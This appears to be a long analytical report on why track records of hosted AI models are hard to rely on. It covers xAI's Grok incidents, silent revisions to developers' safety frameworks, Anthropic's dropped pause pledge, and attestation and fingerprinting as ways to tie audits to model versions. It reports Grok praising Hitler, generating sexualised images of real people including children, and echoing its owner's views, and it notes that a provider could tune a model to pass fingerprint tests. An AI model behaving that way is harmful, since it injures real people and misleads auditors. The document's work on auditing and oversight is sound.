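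xAI said that the July update was independent of the underlying language model. Musk seemed to disagree. In a post of 12 July, which Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces, he said that hours of work on the instructions hadn't solved the problem, and he blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both statements could be partly true. The update may have set off the posts, but an instruction to match the tone of a thread produces praise for Hitler only if the model is fairly willing to write it. Another model might have responded to the same instruction with nothing worse than rudeness.

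xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the worst posts. The old version's record followed the new one in an unusually literal way. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a joke about "MechaHitler", a name Grok had given itself during the scandal. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said and took the same position. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's statement of 15 July, in which the company said it had adjusted the prompts to reduce both problems.

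### What xAI's published prompts revealed

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company promised that the public could comment on "every prompt change that we make to Grok", according to IT-Online.

Publishing Grok's prompts soon proved useful. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated (Czopek, 2025). On 8 July Fortune (2025) could describe the new wording, and it quoted Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that explains what AI can do, who connected the wording with a shift to the right in Grok's answers. The New York Times measured the shift by asking Grok the same questions under successive prompts. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, according to The Decoder's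 *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so the prompt evidently didn't fully determine its answers.

However, the line about political correctness that xAI blamed for the Hitler posts doesn't appear anywhere in the history of its published prompts, as Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. xAI updated the files by hand, and he recommended that it publish each new prompt automatically when it goes into use. Anyone who checked GitHub on the night of 7 July to find out how Grok would behave would not have seen the most important instructions. A published prompt is an unbound claim if nobody outside the company can check that the system is running it.

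Grok's answers also depend on more than its prompt. The Decoder reports that in tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. xAI may have trained the model further or filtered its output, or the search results may have been different. When someone asked for openness about controls other than the prompt, Babuschkin replied, "Good point".

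xAI has still disclosed more than some of its competitors. By November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), it was publishing prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 and the Grok account on X, as well as text that it adds to requests made through the API. The institute found no such openness about the leading models of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The prompts for the API matter to business customers, who might otherwise assume that their own instructions are the only ones the model receives.

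### The sexualised images

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which counted at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

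Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January 2026 to ask how people had been able to share such images on this scale. A week later it opened a formal case, described in its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The law requires X to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly. If a company fails to do so, Ofcom can fine it £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission opened its own proceedings on 26 January, and a bipartisan group of American state attorneys general demanded corrective action. On 3 February Britain's data protection regulator began investigating X and xAI, including whether they had appropriate safeguards in place.

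By 15 January X had told Ofcom that it had introduced measures to stop people from using the Grok account to create intimate images (Ofcom, 2026). This took well over a week from the first reports, while xAI had stopped the Hitler posts in 16 hours. Many of the images appeared in public replies, so they weren't hard to detect. The response was probably slower because the users who asked for the images were getting what they wanted. The people in the photographs bore the harm, and they weren't buying anything from xAI. The market argument gives a vendor little reason to act quickly in such a case.

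Ristea and Mavroudis observe that it is unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which version xAI deployed as the remedy. Ofcom's case page refers only to "a Grok model on X". The remedy could have been a filter, a new prompt, further training or a restriction on who could use the feature. According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Reuters found Grok still generating sexualised images of people, even when users said that the subjects hadn't consented. Without knowing the version, an outsider who gets such an image can't tell whether the fix has failed, hasn't reached their account, or never applied to the service they are using.

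Whether the law applies also depends on which Grok service someone uses. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it couldn't investigate illegal images made in the standalone Grok app, because the Online Safety Act covers chatbots only in some cases, such as when users can share the results with each other. xAI nevertheless blocked the app from producing pictures of real people in revealing clothes. Ofcom reported in October that xAI had later stopped people with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornography with Grok's image generator. Grok's behaviour therefore varies by country as well as by product, so the results of a test in London may not hold for a user in Madrid.

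The regulators can hold X responsible without identifying a version of Grok, because the duties are X's. But if they find against X, buyers will still have to work out whether the finding applies to the version now on sale.

Neither Ofcom nor the Commission had announced a decision by early December 2026. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content and to how X handles reports and complaints. It had not issued a provisional finding. Vergnolle notes that X's three annual risk reports to the EU never assessed Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its service. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also worries that American pressure may weaken the Commission's enforcement.

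An EU ban on AI tools that create sexual deepfakes took effect in December. According to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*, the Commission immediately asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were protecting users from such tools. Grok's failure thus also brought regulatory scrutiny to other companies.

### What the failures cost xAI

The American government's decisions attracted more attention than any other customer's. On 14 July 2025, six days after the Hitler posts, the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The incident didn't make officials withdraw, but such contracts take months to arrange, so the award doesn't show that they had weighed the incident and forgiven it.

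Wired reported in August 2025 that the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, had been preparing to offer xAI's models to the government but dropped the plan, apparently because of the posts. Wired later reported on an internal email telling staff to bring xAI back at the White House's request. Field and Welle reported for The Verge that xAI and the agency reached an agreement that September to let federal agencies use xAI's models.

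Investors and the Pentagon didn't abandon xAI either. On 6 January 2026, while the images were making headlines, the company announced that it had raised $20 billion, though investors may have committed the money before the scandal began. On 12 January, the day Ofcom opened its case, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the Pentagon would put Grok on its networks.

Usage is harder to assess. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025, but it comes from a marketing firm's website and doesn't show how the number changed after each incident. Many of these people may use Grok mainly because it is on X. To avoid it, they would have to ignore a feature of a network they already use, which would do xAI little harm, or leave X, which is a big step to take over one bad answer.

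Scandal may even bring attention that a social network can sell, and the threat of a bad reputation can't deter a seller who expects to gain from notoriety. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy over the images to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle links to.

### Forgiveness or other reasons to buy

Buyers might have stayed because they thought the fault lay in a prompt and not in the model. xAI can rewrite a prompt in minutes, and a business that uses the API supplies most of its own instructions. Such a customer could reasonably think that an incident on X told him little about his own system. (He might have worried more about the change that researchers detected on the grok-4 API in 2025, which attracted far less notice.)

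Even if the prompt caused Grok's failures, xAI was still responsible for them. The February and May incidents showed that one person could change what Grok told the public without anyone else's approval, and the July incident showed that xAI could restore old instructions by accident. Releasing a new model doesn't fix these weaknesses in how xAI controls changes, so a buyer who blamed the prompt rather than Grok 3 should still have trusted xAI less when it launched Grok 4.

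Other buyers may never have considered the incidents important. They might have wanted a capable model, a low price, quick access to posts on X or good relations with Musk. Grok 4's launch makes it especially hard to tell what buyers thought in July 2025, because a new model attracts customers while a scandal drives them away.

If the first explanation were right and buyers forgave only faults in the prompt, they should have punished xAI more for the images, which it never blamed on a rogue employee or a stray instruction. The funding and the Pentagon's announcement show no sign of this. The purchasing agency's behaviour also fits the second explanation better. It reportedly backed out over an incident that xAI blamed on instructions, then returned on orders from above, without any known new evidence about the model. But these are a few large, politically exposed buyers, and what is known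 about the agency comes partly from leaks. Ordinary companies seldom announce that they have rejected a chatbot, so xAI could have lost many such sales without outsiders noticing.

xAI could help settle the matter by publishing separate cancellation figures for its API and its consumer subscriptions. If buyers forgave a faulty prompt, cancellations should have risen among consumers but not among API customers. If buyers simply had other priorities, cancellations should not have risen much in either group.

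### The four questions

The system prompt changed in all three incidents of 2025, though Musk's remark suggests that the weights also contributed to the one in July. In the image case, people outside xAI don't know what changed, either when the problem began or when the company fixed it.

Users noticed Grok's faults in May and July 2025 within hours, but took much longer to learn about the conditions that made such faults likely. Grok's safety team had consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents that the Washington Post described in February 2026 and that Vergnolle cites. That information would have been useful to customers a year earlier.

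By July 2025, xAI's record gave buyers good reason to expect another failure of control, but not praise for Hitler in particular. It was even less useful for predicting the images. The failures did become part of the brand's reputation, since journalists covering each new failure mentioned the earlier ones, and Chauvin and colleagues cite the three prompt incidents together as examples of how hosted models change.

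The known commercial damage to xAI is small. It lost one government agreement for a couple of months, and had to apologise, publish its prompts and restrict its image generator. The largest penalty may still come from Ofcom or the European Commission, for harm done mostly to people who never bought anything from xAI.

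## Safety frameworks and whether a developer's promises hold still

If models change too fast for buyers to judge them, buyers could judge the developer by promises that apply to every version, much as customers in Kreps's theory judge a firm by its known principles. AI developers publish two kinds of document that could supply such principles. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, describes how the developer wants its models to act.

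Written promises are easier to monitor than hosted models, because anyone can save a copy and compare it with the next version. But they give buyers continuity only if they outlast the models, or if developers clearly explain any changes to the promises.

### Tracing 710 commitments

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The collection has 43 versions, counting files that developers replaced without changing the version label. Five developers had published only one labelled version. For the other seven, Zhu traced 710 commitments, including new ones, across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

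1. List every commitment in the older version. A commitment is any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, however weakly, from "must" down to "may".
2. Look for its counterpart in the newer version, and record whether the developer kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. Then list the commitments that are new.
3. Count a change as material if it affects the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result.
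4. Read the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. Ask whether someone who read nothing else would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

If the answer to the last question is yes, the change is announced. If the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change, it is partially announced. Otherwise it is silent. With *A*, *P* and *S* as the numbers of announced, partially announced and silent changes, the silent revision rate is

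*(P + S)/(A + P + S)* under the strict standard and *S/(A + P + S)* under the lenient one.

Developers gave some account of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which developers announced 140, partially announced 134 and made 118 silently. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and silent changes, is 64% (95% interval 59 to 69). The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 30% (26 to 35).

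xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Zhu left the 88 material changes in those revisions out of the rate. Counting them as silent would raise the rate to 71% under the strict standard and 43% under the lenient one.

### How many promises survived

Someone relying on a promise also needs to know how likely it is to survive the next revision. The table uses Zhu's counts, with the number of unchanged commitments calculated by subtraction.

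| Revision | Earlier commitments | Unchanged | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 16 | 47 | 10 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 9 | 56 | 4 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 41 | 9 | 30 | 2 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 9 | 17 | 7 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 23 | 6 | 10 | 48% | 11% |
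| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 25 | 11 | 13 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 40 | 27 | 9 | 4 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 17 | 2 | 11 | 4 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 175 | 109 | 43 | 23 | no account | no account |

About 43% of the earlier commitments stayed unchanged. That is a low share for commitments meant to stay fixed while models change, although the documents last longer than most models. OpenAI's April 2025 framework was still the latest one in Zhu's collection in 2026, after the company had released GPT-5 and several successors.

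Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Zhu counted commitments as weakened even if they also became stronger in another respect, and without those mixed cases the share is 70%. The 75% figure also leaves out 173 new commitments. If all of them counted as strengthenings, the share would be 48%.

Outsiders could have checked some of the weakened promises. Until June 2026, xAI's criterion for deploying a system included a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of honesty. That was a low bar, but anyone could have applied it to each new version of Grok. xAI replaced it with a general statement about acceptable risk. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020–2024. When it announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds, it removed the number and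 the dates.

Developers were also silent about weakenings more often than about strengthenings, at 70% against 52% under the strict standard. Under the lenient standard the figures are 33% and 30%, so nearly all of the difference comes from partial announcements. Developers apparently mentioned the area where they had loosened a promise but were vague about the change. In 2023, for example, OpenAI promised to keep enabling "external research and government access". The next version made outside testing discretionary, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this.

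The gap between weakenings and strengthenings is statistically significant if each change is independent, but changes within one revision are not. Weakenings went unmentioned more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. If both were equally likely to go unmentioned, a split at least that lopsided would happen about 7% of the time. The pattern is suggestive but doesn't show intent. Zhu points out that changelog writers may simply be keen on the new measures.

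### Redlines and replaced files

A redline is a copy of a document with every insertion and deletion marked. Anthropic is the only developer in the study to have published any, for five of the eight revisions Zhu lists. Zhu treated the rate for these five revisions as zero, since every change is visible, and tested this by tracing the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Anthropic's framework. The redline marked all five material changes. Someone who read only the changelog and the notes on Anthropic's website would have missed two of them under the strict standard and one under the lenient standard.

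In those notes, Anthropic (2026) explained two clarifications and said the remaining edits were for "style and clarity". One change missing from the notes affected which internal models Anthropic has to cover in its risk reports. A redline shows such changes and takes the developer almost no effort, but it doesn't show which edits matter. None of Anthropic's documents stated the direction of two of the five changes.

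Other ways of presenting changes made less difference. The strict rate was 70% for revisions announced in prose and 61% for those with an itemised list, but a sample of eight revisions is too small to rule out chance. Longer accounts were hardly more informative. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave out less, though this is also based on only eight accounts.

Zhu also found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version label, the closest equivalent in these documents to a silent update of a model. Most of the edits were trivial, such as correcting a contributor's surname. The two material changes were both in Meta's February 2025 framework. Meta deleted the words "match or" from its scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only equalled the most capable existing ones. The old and new files were both labelled 1.1, so two people could have quoted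 different promises from the same version.

Readers also need the old text to compare versions. Anthropic publishes a changelog for its Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion document written for regulators, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosted them, so readers can see what Anthropic says it changed but cannot verify it.

### How far to trust the count

Zhu was the only human coder. A Claude model helped with the first pass. Zhu then decided 244 of the 710 cases individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45 and making one correction. Other Claude models repeated the coding, and Zhu settled the disagreements using Zhu's own rules. Anthropic, which makes all of these models, is one of the developers under study.

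The coders agreed well on whether a commitment had changed, but less well on whether the developer had announced the change. On a sample of 50 cases, two other Claude models' agreement about announcements fell below the level usually expected even for tentative conclusions. Their overall results were still similar, with strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%.

The strict rate held up better when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, falling only from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. Counting sections instead of single commitments gives a strict rate of 49% and a lenient rate of 20%. Nobody has done the same analysis for other industries, so it is hard to say whether 64% is unusually high.

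### The pledge to pause

The best-known change to any of these frameworks was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, matched capability levels with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

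Anthropic had already softened this pledge before 2026. In October 2024 it replaced one statement of the pledge with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and allowed its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy to approve temporary measures. Zhu found no mention of the change in the changelog and uses it as a leading example of a silent weakening. But version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, still said Anthropic would pause training if a model became capable enough to need the third level of security before that security was ready.

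Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Press reports that the pledge had gone, such as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, were right about the unconditional promise. But Anthropic still commits to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

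- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

"Highly capable" here means, for now, able to compress two years of AI progress at the pace of 2018–2024 into one.

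### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the one that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later levels, such as security against the most capable state attackers, might be impossible for one company. It had also found that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results,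 and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A developer that promises to act on evidence about each model therefore has the same problem as a buyer trying to build a track record.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi gave Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he thought it had broken promises that people had relied on, and had made it harder for anyone to trust it or coordinate with it in future. In his view, breaking a promise has harmful consequences even when there is a strong reason to do it. He also noted that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes, hadn't been at Anthropic when it made the commitments. Karnofsky's position is much like that of Kreps's sellers, who inherit a name.

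Anthropic's argument may be right about safety and still be bad for buyers. Competition was the obvious pressure to break the pledge, so a pledge that lapses when competitors press ahead gives buyers little assurance when they most need it. But a promise the company could not have kept was never worth much, and Anthropic always described the policy as open to revision, so anyone who took it as binding was partly relying on their own reading.

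The new commitments are also harder for outsiders to enforce. Anthropic has to judge how far ahead it is and how safe its rivals are, largely from information the public doesn't have. A buyer could have noticed a breach of the old pledge if Anthropic had announced a threshold and carried on without the matching safeguards. If it carries on now, it can say it didn't have a significant lead.

Anthropic announced at length that it had dropped the pledge, and Zhu counts that change as announced. The same revision contained 85 other material changes. Anthropic promises in the policy to record differences from the previous version in its changelog, but in the entry for 3.0 it describes the new version as a "comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to the announcement. Anthropic does not mention in either place that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger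 safeguards.

It then revised the policy four more times by 8 July. Versions 3.0 to 3.3 each lasted 27 to 43 days, less time than a typical model stays the newest in its line. Most of the changes were minor. Version 3.1 kept 56 of its predecessor's 60 commitments, and version 3.2 gave more power to the trust that helps oversee the company.

### A pause without a promise

Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused anyway. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company had moved early training of its next model from November to January and might delay it further. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called this a proactive step to improve security and alignment, not a response to an incident.

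Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. This is weak evidence that the market rewards caution, because shareholders aren't customers, the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption could also have moved the price.

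The pause is some evidence that a developer can behave better than its written commitments require. Anthropic had said in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. But a voluntary pause is less useful to a buyer than a required one, because the buyer can't tell whether the company will make the same choice next time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei described the company's recent measures as steps "which we hope to formalize over time".

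Amodei also describes how a developer's promises attract recruits. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He says only that something similar sometimes happens with customers. This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, but skilled staff plausibly follow these policies more closely than buyers do. Such staff can also penalize a developer. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, some because they thought it had brought the industry closer to AI that improves itself.

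Anthropic replaced some of its firm commitments with public goals, which it grades itself. Its results on these goals could form a separate track record. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals that Anthropic has completed or substantially modified. One goal, set in February 2026, was to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic declared this goal complete in October, almost three months early. If Anthropic keeps the old wording available, readers can at least see whether it met the original goal or a later, easier one.

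### What the Model Spec and the constitution can promise

Safety frameworks mostly cover catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. A buyer would learn little about how often a model flatters people, even from a framework that never changed. Behaviour documents are closer to what users experience. OpenAI's Model Spec ranges from strict limits on content to qualities such as empathy, and Anthropic uses its constitution to train Claude.

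If a developer trained each new model towards the same document, its models should be more alike, so an old version's record should be a better guide to a new version. In the earlier example, the old record was worth at most 196 tests of the new version. If a shared document halved the typical change between versions, that limit would rise fourfold, to 784 tests.

It is uncertain whether such documents have that effect. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 accepted very different numbers of research papers, although their developer trains its models on a constitution. A general commitment to honesty doesn't specify how strict a reviewer should be, and it may leave much of what users notice similarly unspecified.

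OpenAI also updates the Model Spec frequently, and even its current text can be compatible with very different behaviour. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* describes one case. The journalist, some colleagues and a few Reddit users noticed ChatGPT swearing without being asked to, in the same week that OpenAI updated the Model Spec. He suspected a connection but had no proof. The Model Spec's default is not to swear, but this is only a guideline that the context of a conversation can override, so the users who noticed the change couldn't have said whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

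Standing promises are generally hard to make both specific and stable. Outsiders can tell when a developer breaks a specific promise, such as a required score on an honesty test or a duty to pause, so the developer has a reason to rewrite it when circumstances change. A flexible promise can stay the same for years because it rules out so little.

*SpecEval* (2025), which describes itself as the first systematic audit of models against their own developers' published specifications, appeared more than two years after Anthropic began publicising a constitution. Its software turns each guideline into varied test cases, and language models judge whether the answers comply. This makes it practical to test every new version, though a language model may overlook the same faults as the model it is judging.

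Repeated audits could show continuity only if testers kept using the old guidelines. If a document has 100 equally weighted guidelines and a model breaks ten, it scores 90%. If the developer then deletes five of those ten, the same model passes 90 of 95, or about 95%, without behaving any better. Testing each new model against both the previous and current editions would separate changes in the model from changes in the developer's promises.

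## Rules and technical proposals for tying a record to a version

Test results, like written promises, help buyers only if they know which system the results describe, and buyers of hosted models often don't know. OpenAI gave GPT-4o five major updates in a year under one name, and Ofcom's case about the sexualised images on X doesn't specify a version of Grok. Researchers have proposed several ways to tie a finding to one version of a system, and lawmakers in California and the EU now require developers to document some changes to their models.

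### Bound and unbound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis take their idea from software security, where researchers report a flaw against exact version numbers and anyone can check whether they are running one of those versions. With hosted models, people have only a name, or identifier. The identifier is stable over a context (a period, a country or a group of users) if it points to the same configuration throughout. A claim about the system is bound if the identifier is stable over the whole context in which people will rely on the claim.

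Git, a tool programmers use to store versions of their code, has three ways to refer to a version, each more stable than the last. A branch name moves to the newest version by design. A tag marks a particular release, but stays there only because people agree not to move it. A commit hash is a long number that Git calculates from the content, so different content has a different hash. An alias such as "gpt-4o" works like a branch and a dated snapshot works like a tag, but customers of hosted models have no equivalent of the hash.

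A statement such as "this model refuses to help with weapons" therefore combines two claims. The first is that some configuration refused when testers examined it, and the second is that the model's name still refers to that configuration. A vendor can make the second claim false by changing the configuration behind the name, even though the first remains true.

Ristea and Mavroudis count an identifier as unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations, but they give no test for what is material. A rewritten system prompt probably counts as a material difference, while a new chip that slightly changes the rounding probably doesn't. Lawmakers have also had trouble defining which changes are material.

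### An audit that no longer applies

Suppose that on 1 March an auditor sends 3,000 requests for dangerous help to a hosted model called "model-m". The model refuses them all, so by the rule of three its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, and the auditor certifies it. On 1 April the provider loosens a misuse filter that had been blocking too many harmless questions, without renaming the model or announcing the change. On 1 May a school buys access because of the certificate, which is based on tests done before the filter changed.

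In the earlier notation, *r(model-m, 1 March)* and *r(model-m, 1 May)* are now different configurations. The certificate is still true of the March configuration, but the school is using the May configuration, which the auditor never saw.

If the school repeated the test and found 12 failures in 3,000 requests, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If the failure rate hadn't changed, all 12 failures would fall in the second run only about once in 4,000 times. But the school couldn't tell whether the provider had changed the system or the auditor had scored the answers more leniently than the school did. The auditor couldn't retest the March configuration to find out, because it would no longer be available.

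Ristea and Mavroudis see two options for an auditor in this position, both burdensome. The auditor can repeat the audit on a fixed schedule whether or not anything has changed, or treat every answer as possibly coming from an uncertified system. A fixed schedule also leaves periods when the certificate is out of date. If audits are six months apart and an undeclared change happens at a random time, that period would last three months on average.

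### Four technical proposals

| Proposal | What it establishes | Whom customers have to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived snapshots | The vendor offers this version as fixed | The vendor | Running many old models |
| Itemised changelogs | What the vendor reports having changed | The vendor, and its knowledge of its own system | Staff time and some embarrassment |
| Hardware attestation | The answer came from a configuration that an auditor recorded | The chip maker, and the vendor to set it up properly | New hardware, engineering and key management |
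| Outside fingerprinting | The system has probably not changed | The tester | Constant testing, which can miss narrow or disguised changes |

Long-lived snapshots are the simplest of these. If vendors kept each version for three years, the firm with 500 tasks a day could collect about 550,000 tasks on one version, enough to rule out failure rates above roughly 1 in 180,000. But a vendor that released a version every ten weeks would then have about 16 on sale at once, compared with five if it kept each for a year. It would need computers ready for each one, however few customers still used it. It could save money by reserving retired versions for researchers, who need them to repeat old tests. Customers would also have to trust the vendor that a snapshot hadn't changed. Outside monitoring has so far supported OpenAI's claim that its snapshots stay the same, but Ristea and Mavroudis point out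 that the configuration could change under the same dated name, and customers can't verify it.

An itemised changelog would at least let customers know when to test again. Zhu argues that developers should have to list every change to their safety frameworks, because a justification explains why a document changed without showing exactly what changed. The same reasoning applies to models. A useful entry would give the time of the change, the model names and users affected, the part of the configuration that changed, and the results of any tests the vendor repeated. This should take little extra work, since vendors need much of this information to diagnose their own faults.

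A vendor may leave things out of its change log, as xAI did when its published prompts omitted the line it blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler. It also may not know what a change will do. OpenAI didn't realise that its April 2025 update would make GPT-4o flatter people, but customers would have known what to look for if a log entry had mentioned the new reward signal from users' ratings. Outsiders can also check some logs against their own observations. According to Zhu, the non-profit Midas Project already records edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones.

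Attestation would give customers something closer to Git's hash. Ristea and Mavroudis describe how it could work:

1. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that is designed to reveal any tampering.
2. When the system starts, the provider commits to the exact weights and serving configuration.
3. The hardware produces a report that links this configuration to a signing key.
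4. The system signs every answer with that key.
5. A customer checks the signature and compares the report with the one that the auditor recorded.

Customers never see the weights, but a change to any attested part of the system produces a different attestation report, so a vendor can't conceal the change by making the new system answer like the old one. Customers could also find out if they were given different configurations at the same time. Cryptographers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs that would let a provider prove it had used a particular model without revealing the model.

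Attestation fails if the provider controls the whole attestation system, and Ristea and Mavroudis say running it at commercial scale would need infrastructure that AI systems don't yet have. Attestation might also flag too many changes. If each of OpenAI's many configuration codes stood for a slightly different set-up, an auditor would have to approve a long list of reports, even though most of the systems behave the same. Attestation also shows only that a system is the same as before. Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard was there at launch, so the reports could have matched while some customers got weakened answers.

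Fingerprinting, or repeating the same prompts to see whether the answers change, is cheap and doesn't need the provider's help. But a provider that knows the prompts could tune a new configuration to give the expected answers. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore suggest splitting the prompts into a public set, which anyone can use to repeat the check, and a private set that changes over time. If the answers to the private prompts shift but the answers to the public ones don't, the provider may have tuned the model to pass. The tester would also have to make the private prompts look like ordinary traffic by sending them from varied accounts and locations.

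They recommend attestation for important regulatory decisions and fingerprinting for continuous monitoring. This seems sensible, because regulators, unlike most customers, can demand a vendor's cooperation. With either method, somebody still has to test the new system after a change.

### What counts as a changed model in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting later fine-tuning. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The National Law Review lists this requirement among those already in effect.

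The act doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a report. Each of these vendors therefore largely decides when it has to inform the public, but it must publish and follow its framework, and may not make materially false statements about doing so. Vendors have a reason to choose a vague criterion, because ignoring a clear one could put them in violation of the act.

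After substantially changing a model, a developer must publish a new report under SB 53, but the report doesn't have to list what changed. The developer must publish a justification, within 30 days, only for material changes to its safety framework, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the act doesn't define those either. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore overstate the act when they describe it as requiring developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification to an AI system.

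The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. Large developers also have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The report need not include an identifier that ties the results to a particular snapshot.

"Catastrophic" means contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter users would therefore barely appear in these summaries, even if its developer considered the change substantial.

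Developers must also report critical safety incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Buyers would want to know which version did this, but the act exempts the reports from public-records requests and doesn't require the state to ask for the version.

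### One model from training to retirement in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep their documentation up to date. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to things such as public health or security. These duties apply to a "model", which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat as starting with the large training run that gives it its general abilities and including everything its developer does to it afterwards. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) summarises the result of such changes as "never a new model". The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what counts as the same model.

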